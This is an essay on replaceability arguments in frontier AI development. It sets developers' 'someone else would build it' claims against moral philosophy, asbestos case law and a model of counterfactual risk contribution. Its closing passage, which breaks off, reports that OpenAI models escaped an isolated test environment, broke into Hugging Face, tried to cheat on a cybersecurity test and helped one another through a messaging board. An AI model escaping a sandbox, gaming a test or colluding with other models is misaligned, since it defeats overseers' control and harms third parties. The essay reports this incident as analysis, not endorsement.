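# Replaceability arguments in frontier AI: when "someone else would build it" reduces a developer's share of catastrophic risk

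## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A replaceability argument is the claim that an act adds little or no harm because someone else would do it, or do worse, if the actor did not. Courts have heard it in disputes over coal mines and oil wells. In artificial intelligence, people use it mainly to defend frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

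These companies need such a defence because their own leaders describe the technology as dangerous. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, the company says AI may be one of the most "world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history", and acknowledges that it is building it. More than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but the industry carried on. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes this to technical feasibility, scientific ambition, profit, and the belief that if we do not develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, "a less scrupulous competitor will". On this view, OpenAI or Meta would go on if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, and China would not slow down if the United States did.

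### Premises and conclusion

Written out for a single developer, the argument runs as follows.

1. If we do not build this system, another developer will build a similar one at about the same time.
2. The other developer's system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
3. We are responsible only for the difference we make: the harm that follows if we build, minus the harm that would have followed if we had not.
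4. So building the system adds little or nothing to the harm we are responsible for, and we may build it.

Predicting what the other developer would do is a hard factual question, and no amount of information about competitors will settle the moral question of what a developer is responsible for.

The phrase "at least as dangerous" can mean that the rival's system would be about as dangerous as ours, so the same thing happens without us (the "no difference" version), or that it would be more dangerous, so something worse happens without us (the "better us" version). The second version has a stronger conclusion, because if building prevents harm, a developer may even have a duty to build.

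The "no difference" version depends on whether rivals are willing to build the same system, whether they have the chips, money and staff to do it, and how soon they could finish. They must also be able to build it without the developer's work. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a doubt about this, perhaps unintentionally, in a July 2017 email. He forwarded an article about China's AI plans to his colleagues and wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" (published in OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). A rival that obtains its technology from a developer may not be able to produce the same technology if that developer stops.

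The "better us" version requires evidence that the developer tests its models more thoroughly than its rival, guards them better or is more willing to hold one back, and that this difference will last through years of competition. It still requires some of the evidence about rivals' abilities, because a reckless rival that never builds the system does no damage. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival would build a system in the developer's place, the rival's system must be more than twice as dangerous as the developer's for the developer to lower the expected risk by building.

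The comparison also has to cover every kind of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), call a risk catastrophic if it is the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they argue that AI poses several independent risks of this kind. Technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, could remove the risk that a misaligned system takes over, but people could still misuse an aligned one. A developer with the best alignment team has therefore shown an advantage on only one of these risks.

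The two versions of the argument are hard to combine. If a developer is interchangeable with its rivals, it has no safety advantage over them. Rare talent and unusual methods may well give a developer such an advantage, but they would also make it harder for rivals to replace, so its absence might delay the technology. Anyone who relies on both claims at once has to explain how a company can be exceptionally cautious but otherwise ordinary. This is possible, but it needs a separate argument, which developers do not give in their best-known statements.

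### How developers have used it

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and the two publicly launched OpenAI that December. The email became public through the lawsuit Musk brought against Altman in 2024. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reprints it from the court file.

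Altman moves from one version of the argument to the other in consecutive sentences, from the claim that AI will arrive whatever anyone does to a preference about who should build it first. The claim does not support the preference. Even if humanity cannot stop AI, Google might not build it first, or soon, and might not handle the result worse than a newcomer would. Altman offered no evidence about Google's conduct, but he did sketch a developer that might deserve more trust. The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and the project would support all regulation. Such a plan is evidence only while the developer keeps to it. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the organisation realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, and in March 2019 it announced a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit.

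Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is more guarded and never says that someone else would build the technology if Anthropic did not. It says that Anthropic trains large models because safety research needs them. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Paid access to another company's models would not be enough, because research on a model's inner workings requires building one. This argument is about a benefit that Anthropic adds, and it could hold even if there were no rivals. But the document also warns that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier", which assumes that others would keep advancing the frontier without Anthropic.

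The same document contains the main objection, that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic writes that it must make every effort to prevent this. The document also says that the company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, put safety research ahead of public release, and began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. That decision follows from replaceability reasoning, because a release adds less when the public already has something nearly as capable.

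By January 2026 Anthropic had put both versions of the argument into one sentence, writing that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet", which is fair. The weak point is the word "regardless", since powerful AI could be coming with or without Anthropic and still arrive sooner because of it. Anthropic itself warned about such acceleration in 2023.

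Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has used the factual half of the argument but drawn a different conclusion from it. "We're only one actor in this space", he said at Stanford in May 2026, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) transcribed. He compared developers' position to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. A company that takes more time over safety loses ground, so "a defector has some advantage". This explains why a developer keeps going, but it doesn't show that the developer's work is harmless, because the payoffs in the dilemma are the company's own gains and losses, while the replaceability argument concerns harm to everyone else.

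Hassabis also does not treat the outcome as fixed. He said that if he had been able to choose, researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and it would have arrived perhaps ten years later. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described the field as "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race and proposed an American standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. He holds that these companies could slow the race only by acting together. Anthropic acted on a similar view in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development under certain conditions. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

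The rivals also make the "better us" claim against one another. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) says the major theme of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose on the race to build superintelligence is that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen thinks they are sincere, and he may be right, but if three developers each claim to be safer than the other two, at least two are wrong.

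OpenAI's early history shows how quickly such distrust can develop among a company's own founders. In September 2017 two of its co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating "an AGI dictatorship". In the same email, also reprinted by Internal Tech Emails, they told Musk that the company structure under negotiation could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk resigned as co-chair the following February and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google and within eight years had given rise to another competitor. Each new competitor makes it easier for the others to say that someone else would build it.

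### Krueger's reply

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, rejects the prediction that both versions depend on. On February 2, 2026, he told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence Number 025*, 2026) that the main American argument against stopping the race to superintelligence is that it is inevitable: "If we don't do it, then China will." He replied, "This is false." He argued that superintelligent AI would need advanced chips, which very few suppliers can make, so governments could halt the race by eliminating the chips and the factories that produce them. Krueger allowed that cheaper methods might exist but thought even this one was worth the cost.

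In a later answer at the same meeting, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Krueger listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the companies' motives, along with money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. He thought the chief executives were frightened and would welcome something that defused the race, but that they mistakenly believed nothing could.

This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can stop AI, but a weaker one to a company that asks what would happen if it alone withdrew tomorrow. That company could accept Krueger's account of the supply chain and still point out that its rivals can go on buying chips until governments act, which Krueger told the committee would take time at the international level. His testimony does add an option besides building and leaving the field to others, since a developer could press governments for the controls that would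 stop everyone. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies did call for restraint, although Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

### Measuring a developer's share of the risk

Disputes about replaceability often depend on which quantity a speaker means, and a small example helps to distinguish the quantities. Suppose a campsite in dry woodland has four fire pits, all in use, and each campfire has a 1% chance of starting a wildfire that night. Anna is using one of the pits, and one more camper is waiting for a pit to come free. He is slightly more careful than Anna, so his fire would have a 0.9% chance of starting a wildfire.

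Anna's gross risk is 1%. An AI company's gross risk is the risk from its own models and conduct, without subtracting anything for what others would have done.

Anna's counterfactual contribution is the wildfire risk to the woodland with her fire, minus the risk if she had gone home. The waiting camper would have taken her pit, so the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points, which illustrates the "no difference" version of the argument. If the waiting camper had been careless, with a 1.5% chance of starting a wildfire, Anna's contribution would have been about minus 0.5 percentage points. She could then have used the "better us" version and said that her fire made the woodland safer.

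Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a stated baseline, the situation used for comparison. For the same fire, Anna's marginal risk is about one percentage point compared with an empty pit, but zero compared with the same night last summer, when four similar fires were burning. Counterfactual contribution is marginal risk measured against the world in which the actor abstained. AI companies can choose other baselines, such as a world without AI, the models of an earlier year or their competitors' current models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes one developer that sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

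In AI, the gap between gross risk and counterfactual contribution could be very wide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If the rival would have run the same risk in their place, the officials could report a counterfactual contribution of roughly zero for a programme with at least a 10% chance of ending in disaster.

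The replaceability discount does the most damage when several developers share a risk limit. Such a limit, also called a risk budget, caps the total catastrophic risk from all developers together, so it works only if the risks counted against it reflect that total. Suppose the campsite warden permits fires only while the chance of a wildfire stays below 2%. Four fires bring it to nearly 4%, so a warden who adds up gross risks will have two of them put out. If the campers instead report their counterfactual contributions of 0.1% each, the warden counts a total of only 0.4% and lets all four fires burn. Each report is accurate, because the man at the gate would have taken any one of the pits, but the total is too low because he could not have taken all four.

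## Whether making no difference excuses taking part

A camper may be wrong to light a fire even if it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a wildfire. Whether she is wrong depends on the third premise of the replaceability argument, that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Philosophers have debated this premise for half a century, and one of their first examples was a scientist who developed weapons.

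### The weapons scientist and the bean thieves

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, imagined a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover noted that people had defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. He thought that this excuse, if valid, would cover almost any terrible act, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or torturer. He still found the argument difficult to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

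The same paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), also deals with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes this is true. An election has an absolute threshold, so a candidate with 999 votes loses to one with 1,000, and a vote that doesn't change who wins makes no difference. But some harms come in degrees. If I run an electric heater during a power shortage, everyone's power cut may last a hundredth of a second longer, which nobody will notice. For harms of this kind, Glover proposed a principle of divisibility. If 100 acts like mine together cause one noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm and can't treat my share as zero.

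He defended the principle with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan another raid but begin to have moral doubts. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so one bandit proposes that each of them take a single bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but no villager can notice what any one bandit took. Anyone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero must conclude that the bandits did nothing wrong in the second raid.

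The principle does not show that the weapons scientist acts wrongly, however. Each bandit takes 100 beans that the village would otherwise have kept, whereas if the scientist refused, a colleague would do the work. A bandit would be in the scientist's position if a hundred-and-first bandit were waiting outside the village to replace him. Frontier developers are few and each does a great deal, so they cannot plausibly say that their contribution is too small to notice. Like the scientist, they have to argue that someone else would take their place.

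Glover answered the scientist by looking for side effects. The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, while his replacement probably would not have chosen a job for its usefulness. If he refuses on principle, he may influence his colleagues, and he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and worked as slowly as he could without being fired, he would have to deceive people constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it next. A party that loses votes, for example, looks less likely to win and so loses more.

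Glover admitted that side effects do not always make refusing the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have much more influence by refusing. A leading AI company's situation is closer to Russell's.

### George and his integrity

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams published a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his book with J. J. C. Smart. George is an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will probably go to a man with no such scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal. George can therefore make the "better us" version of the replaceability argument, and a utilitarian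 would tell him to take the job.

Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, and that a utilitarian who tells George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences is attacking his integrity. But Williams accepted that integrity can sometimes be outweighed. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, discusses another of his examples alongside Glover's scientist. In it, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. Nineteen people will certainly live if Jim acts, whereas George, as a reluctant chemist, would at most slow a weapons programme, and might not do even that.

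The integrity objection is more useful to employees than to companies. A company doesn't have a conscience to betray in the way George does, and its staff may disagree about what their integrity requires. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe could feel that refusing to work on the most dangerous systems would itself be a betrayal.

### Parfit's two gunmen

Derek Parfit (1984) treated the question more systematically in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He began with a case in which the replaceability argument is clearly right. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift that will save them. Five people are willing to help, and one of them could instead save ten other people on his own. If the five share the credit equally, each saves twenty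 miners, which seems better than saving ten people elsewhere. But if the fifth rescuer joins the others, the ten people die and no more miners are saved. Parfit concluded that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it.

People who reject replaceability as an excuse for harm usually accept it in rescues like this one, so they have to explain the difference. One possible explanation is overdetermination, where several acts are each enough to cause the harm, so removing any one of them changes nothing. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Since neither shot leaves the man worse off given the other, Parfit accepted that neither gunman, taken singly, harms him. But if we judge each act only by its own effects, then neither gunman acts wrongly, which Parfit called absurd. He therefore added the principle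 that an act may be wrong, even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit then needed a rule for who belongs to the group that together causes a harm. If gunmen X and Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for the two gunmen but not for five people standing on a platform where four would be enough, because there is no single smallest group, and any one of the five can say that the others were enough. Julia Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted his rules left out the acts he had meant them to cover.

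The rules are also hard to apply to a replacement who never acts. Both gunmen fired, but the colleague who would have taken the weapons job has done nothing yet. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause takes effect before another can. Both situations occur in frontier AI, where some rivals are already building similar systems and others might expand only if a competitor left the field.

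Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough, provided we ask what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill the victim and acted wrongly. If they agreed on the shooting beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The case is difficult when each is certain that the other will shoot and has done nothing to bring that about. Parfit thought that blame might then depend on their motives. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the group principle but gives intentions a larger role, since they help determine whether the act is permissible.

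Parfit's draft also makes a distinction that is useful for judging developers. Suppose two people are doing something harmful, and the harm will end only if both stop. If stopping alone would change nothing, they are in what Parfit called a flat valley. Each should then stop if there is the slightest chance that the other will too, because stopping cannot make the outcome worse and might make it better. If stopping alone would make the outcome worse, they are on what he called a lower peak, and each needs to predict what the other will do.

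A developer who uses the "no difference" version is, by its own account, in a flat valley, where stopping alone would make the outcome no worse. That gives it a reason to stop, since rivals might follow. Only the "better us" version puts it on a lower peak, where stopping alone would make the outcome worse. Stopping has costs, and Parfit accepted that even a small pointless cost turns a flat valley into a lower peak. But the developer then has to compare the cost with the chance that rivals would follow. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that if they followed, the risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people would fall from 10% to 5%. On these invented figures, stopping would save 50,000 lives in expectation.

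### Kagan's chickens

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also tried to avoid appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference to how many chickens suffer. But a shopper who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering, which Kagan assumes is greater than the buyer's enjoyment of eating it. The expected harm is the same if the butcher orders 50 or 144 at a time, because the larger order offsets the lower chance of triggering it.

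The butcher's order depends on the day's total sales. If he sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. This is true even of the customer who bought the fiftieth chicken, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. In general, if *n* people act, one of them triggers a total harm *B*, and their acts produce a total benefit *g*, each act has an expected value of (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit.

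Kagan allowed an exception for a hypothetical shopper who has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. His purchase would be the sixty-seventh and would change nothing. Kagan said that, apart from any influence on other people, a consequentialist has no objection to it.

A developer who says that someone else would build the same system is claiming to have received a call like this, but its evidence is usually much weaker. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the next person in the queue will buy a chicken if I don't, and otherwise she will buy nothing. The expected harm of my purchase is then a tenth of a chicken, and it is zero only if she is certain to replace me. Kagan's method therefore discounts the expected harm only in proportion to how likely replacement is.

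In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan and others who appeal to expected consequences have not answered the inefficacy objection. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses his related point that even if my drive pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, "an entire planet of other people" would have pushed them over it a moment later. She finds one exception, in which global emissions peak exactly at a threshold and every drive is needed to reach it, but considers it very unlikely. A large developer's absence could shift events by more than a moment, so Budolfson's point excuses a developer less than it excuses a driver.

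Nefsky's own objection, in a 2011 reply to Kagan, concerns harms that may have no trigger. Kagan considered a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. He argued that such a machine is impossible, because the victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on, so his report must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. Nefsky answered that the last switch need not be responsible for the change. She compared the victim to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near the boundary, a fluctuation in the machine or the room might make the meter jump, and it might have jumped without the last increase.

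*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan against this example. If we hold the fluctuation fixed, the meter jumps only once the voltage reaches some minimum, so one of the increases did matter, even if it was an earlier one. That seems right about the meter, but it is less convincing where the thing that matters is itself imprecise. One commenter on the post gave the example of two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, who have surely divided it fairly even if one gets an extra drop.

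Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that even if an act makes no difference to a result, people can have a reason to do it, because it can still help to bring the result about. She believes that many voters already see their votes this way. The resulting duties are imperfect, which means that a person must cut down on driving or flying enough of the time but need not avoid every trip. Such duties suit people who make thousands of small choices, but they give less guidance to a company deciding whether to train one very dangerous model.

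### Taking the job

William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, gave replaceability its best-known defence in his 2014 paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that many people who want to do good should take a highly paid job, even a morally controversial one, and give away much of the salary. If an altruist turns down a job at a bank, somebody else will take it and the bank will do about as much harm, but the other person will probably donate much less. The same reasoning applies to helpful jobs, since a charity that loses one good applicant can often hire another who is almost as good. A strength of MacAskill's argument is that it treats harmful and helpful jobs alike, as Parfit's principle about the miners would require.

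His argument fits an employee who fills an existing vacancy much better than it fits a founder. OpenAI's founders created a new competitor and new jobs, and the resulting harm could have happened unchanged without them only if others had started a similar company.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, faced the employee's version in 2025, when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In an essay about the move, he wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such serious risks on everyone alive. He also separated whether Anthropic does good overall from whether he would do good by working there. The distinction is sound, because a person can improve an institution that ought not to exist. But an employee who would do the job better than his replacement still has to consider, as Glover's scientist does,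 what else he could do with his time. For a philosopher of AI risk, that might include arguing for laws that would restrain every company.

Many philosophers would object that these comparisons leave out what Robert Nozick called side constraints, which are limits on what we may do to other people, even to prevent worse. If I may not kill one person to stop a stranger from killing two, then a developer may not do something equally wrong to stop a rival from doing more of it. But building an AI system, like driving a car, imposes a risk of death rather than a certain death, so defenders of side constraints have to say how much risk is too much. Any limit they set would surely rule out a 1% chance of killing 100 million people. Parfit thought that a nuclear engineer should not ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

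A related objection rests on the difference between doing harm and allowing it. A developer whose system kills people has done harm, while one that declines to build has at most allowed harm if a rival's system kills them instead. Kagan explains that consequentialists ignore this difference because they compare only how history would go after each choice. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will not simply subtract the rival's risk from the developer's, which is how a counterfactual contribution is calculated.

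Complicity offers another ground for blame. Christopher Kutz, whose account Nefsky examines, holds that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share responsibility for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. If we go on a picnic and you spread the blanket over someone's flowers while I fetch the drinks, I may owe the gardener an apology even though I did nothing wrong. Nefsky asks why taking part should make an act wrong if it could not have changed the outcome. Kutz's account also applies more easily to employees of one company than to rival companies, because only the employees share a project.

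### Asbestos and the "but for" test

Courts that award compensation normally ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test would clear both gunmen in Parfit's shooting. Hart and Honoré, whose work on causation in the law Parfit quotes, wrote that in such cases of overdetermination the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also ask whether an act was sufficient for the harm. American courts have done something similar when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. They generally hold a person who negligently started one of the fires liable.

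*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* raised a slightly different problem. Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Medical experts could not tell whose asbestos had caused it, so each employer could say that another's might have. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims for lack of proof. In 2002 the House of Lords reversed that decision and held that a worker only had to show that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease.

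Strictly speaking, this was a problem of missing evidence rather than overdetermination, since one employer's asbestos might have done all the damage. But the judges refused to let every negligent employer escape liability by blaming the others. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma. English courts treat asbestosis differently because it gets worse with each exposure. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld an award that made one employer pay 75% of a worker's damages, since others had exposed him too. Dividing damages this way is close to Glover's principle of divisibility.

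The asbestos cases give only partial guidance on replaceability. The employers did not argue that a competitor would otherwise have exposed the workers. Courts have faced that kind of argument more directly in disputes over fossil fuels. The asbestos employers had also already breached a duty of care, so the cases do not show when building a risky product is itself a breach.

### Which theories accept the discount

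Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own expected results, accept the replaceability discount whenever the prediction that someone else would build the system is well founded. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this position, arguing that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, my refusal achieves nothing, and excusing me is the "plainly correct verdict". The same post accepts that consequentialists would have a problem if people who all successfully followed their theory still produced a disaster together. Rival developers could be in this position if each correctly predicts that the others will build.

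Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if everyone followed them. They would probably reject a rule that lets any developer build a dangerous system whenever its rivals would, because all of them might then build it. People who ask "What if everyone did that?" reach a similar conclusion, but Glover, following David Lyons, doubted that the question helps. If "that" means taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, nothing would change if every scientist did it. Leaving the behaviour of others out of the description may lead to worse results, as when a country disarms alone because everyone ought to disarm, and may be destroyed as a result.

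Parfit's original group principle rules out the discount for replaceability when several developers are each building a system that could cause the harm on its own, but it doesn't clearly apply when rivals are only waiting to build one. Defenders of side constraints can allow the discount while a developer's own risk stays below the level they consider permissible, but above that level they treat what rivals would do as irrelevant.

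Even an act consequentialist may reduce the developer's share of the risk only for rivals that would build the system regardless of what the developer does, and only in proportion to how likely they are to do so. If a rival builds it because the developer does, the risk the rival creates is part of the difference the developer makes.

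## The parts of a developer's counterfactual contribution

To estimate the difference a developer makes, we have to count both the rivals it displaces and the rivals it spurs on. A formula separates these two effects. It is a simplified model made for this report, not an established result, and its example numbers are invented.

### Building the formula

Let *r* be the developer's gross risk per year. If the developer abstained, this risk would disappear, but rivals would supply some of what it withheld. The substitution rate, *s*, is the fraction they would supply. Their version might be more or less dangerous, so let *m* be its risk relative to the developer's version. If *m* is 1.5, rivals would create 1.5 times as much risk by supplying the same thing.

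Rivals then add back a risk of *r* × *s* × *m*. Subtracting this from *r* leaves *r*(1 − *s·m*), which we call the replacement term. For Anna's campfire, where *s* was 1 and *m* was 0.9, this term is again 0.1 percentage points.

Anna's fire did not change how the other campers behaved, but a frontier developer's work does affect its rivals. The acceleration effect, *a*, is the extra risk a developer causes by making them move faster, spend more or test less. Finally, *b* is the risk it removes from them through safety research, example and policy work. Altogether:

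**Contribution = *r*(1 − *s·m*) + *a* − *b***

Any risk that rivals would create whether or not the developer existed is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out. A developer that makes its own system very safe does not protect anyone from the unsafe systems that others are building, unless its work also changes those systems, which is the effect *b* measures.

The formula adds probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. It also uses a single number for *m*. If several rivals would fill the gap, *m* is an average weighted by how much each would supply. For example, if 80% of the replacement came from a company just as careful as the developer and 20% from one three times as risky, *m* would be 1.4. A developer that compared itself only with the riskier company would put *m* at 3.

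Replaceability also applies to *b*, as it did to Parfit's fifth rescuer. If a rival would have published a safety method a year later, the developer that published it first can count only the risk the method removed during that year.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's gross risk is 0.5 percentage points a year and its replacement would be 1.5 times as risky. If acceleration and safety benefits cancel out (*a* = *b*), the developer lowers total risk only if *s·m* is greater than 1, so *s* must exceed 0.67. At a substitution rate of 0.9, the replacement term is −0.175, so the developer slightly lowers total risk.

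Suppose the developer also adds 0.3 points of risk by accelerating its rivals and removes 0.1 through its safety work. Its contribution becomes +0.025, so the world is slightly more dangerous with the developer in it. At a substitution rate of 0.5, the contribution rises to +0.325. The table gives these results and a few variations, all with *r* = 0.5.

| *s* | *m* | *a* | *b* | Replacement term | Contribution |
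|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.175 | −0.175 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.175 | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.125 | +0.325 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.220 | −0.020 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.050 | +0.250 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.175 | −0.075 |

At *s* = 0.9, the developer's net contribution to risk is positive only because we assume it adds more risk by accelerating its rivals (*a*) than it removes by helping them (*b*). Once *a* exceeds *b* by 0.175 points, the whole advantage of displacing a worse competitor is gone. But the result is so close to zero that raising *m* from 1.5 to 1.6, or *s* from 0.9 to 0.94, makes it negative again. The sign is much harder to change at *s* = 0.5, where the replacement would have to be more than 2.8 times as risky as the developer.

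The values of *s* and *a* depend on how rivals respond, which later sections examine. Most of the evidence on *m* and *b* is about how developers compare and whether they copy one another's safety practices.

### Grades for carefulness

Nobody has measured *m* directly. The closest substitutes are published comparisons of safety practices, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that organised the March 2023 call for a moratorium, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the experts was David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that the race could be stopped. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

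*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, has the same two companies at the top, Anthropic with 34% and OpenAI with 33%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Rankings below the top two vary more between trackers. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

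These comparisons are good evidence that some developers test more, disclose more and make firmer promises than others, but they don't give a value for *m*. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's in the index and about twice xAI's in the framework review, but these are not ratios of risk. A company with twice the score might be half as likely to cause a catastrophe, or only slightly less likely.

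One reason is that the overall grades cover much besides catastrophic risk. The index averages six domains, whose indicators include watermarking, user privacy and the quality of whistleblowing policies. In existential safety, the domain closest to the subject, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The Future of Life Institute also reports criticism that companies promote their products as "safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If *m* were 1.05, the replacement term would be negative only at a substitution rate above 95%.

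The graders also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this. The SaferAI researchers gave credit for written commitments regardless of quality, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. A company may also ignore its commitments. The same researchers note that xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

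A company with weak safeguards and a weaker model may create less catastrophic risk than one with good safeguards and the strongest model. Mistral came last in the index, and DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. The rivals best able to replace a leading developer have similar capabilities, and they also have the most similar grades in the index. If Anthropic closed, its customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google before Mistral. So a developer should be suspicious of an estimate that combines a high *s* based on its strongest competitor with a high *m* based on its most careless one.

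### Break-ins during safety tests

Events in the summer of 2026 were a rare chance to see how several developers' models behaved in similar circumstances. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and had helped one another through an internal messaging board.

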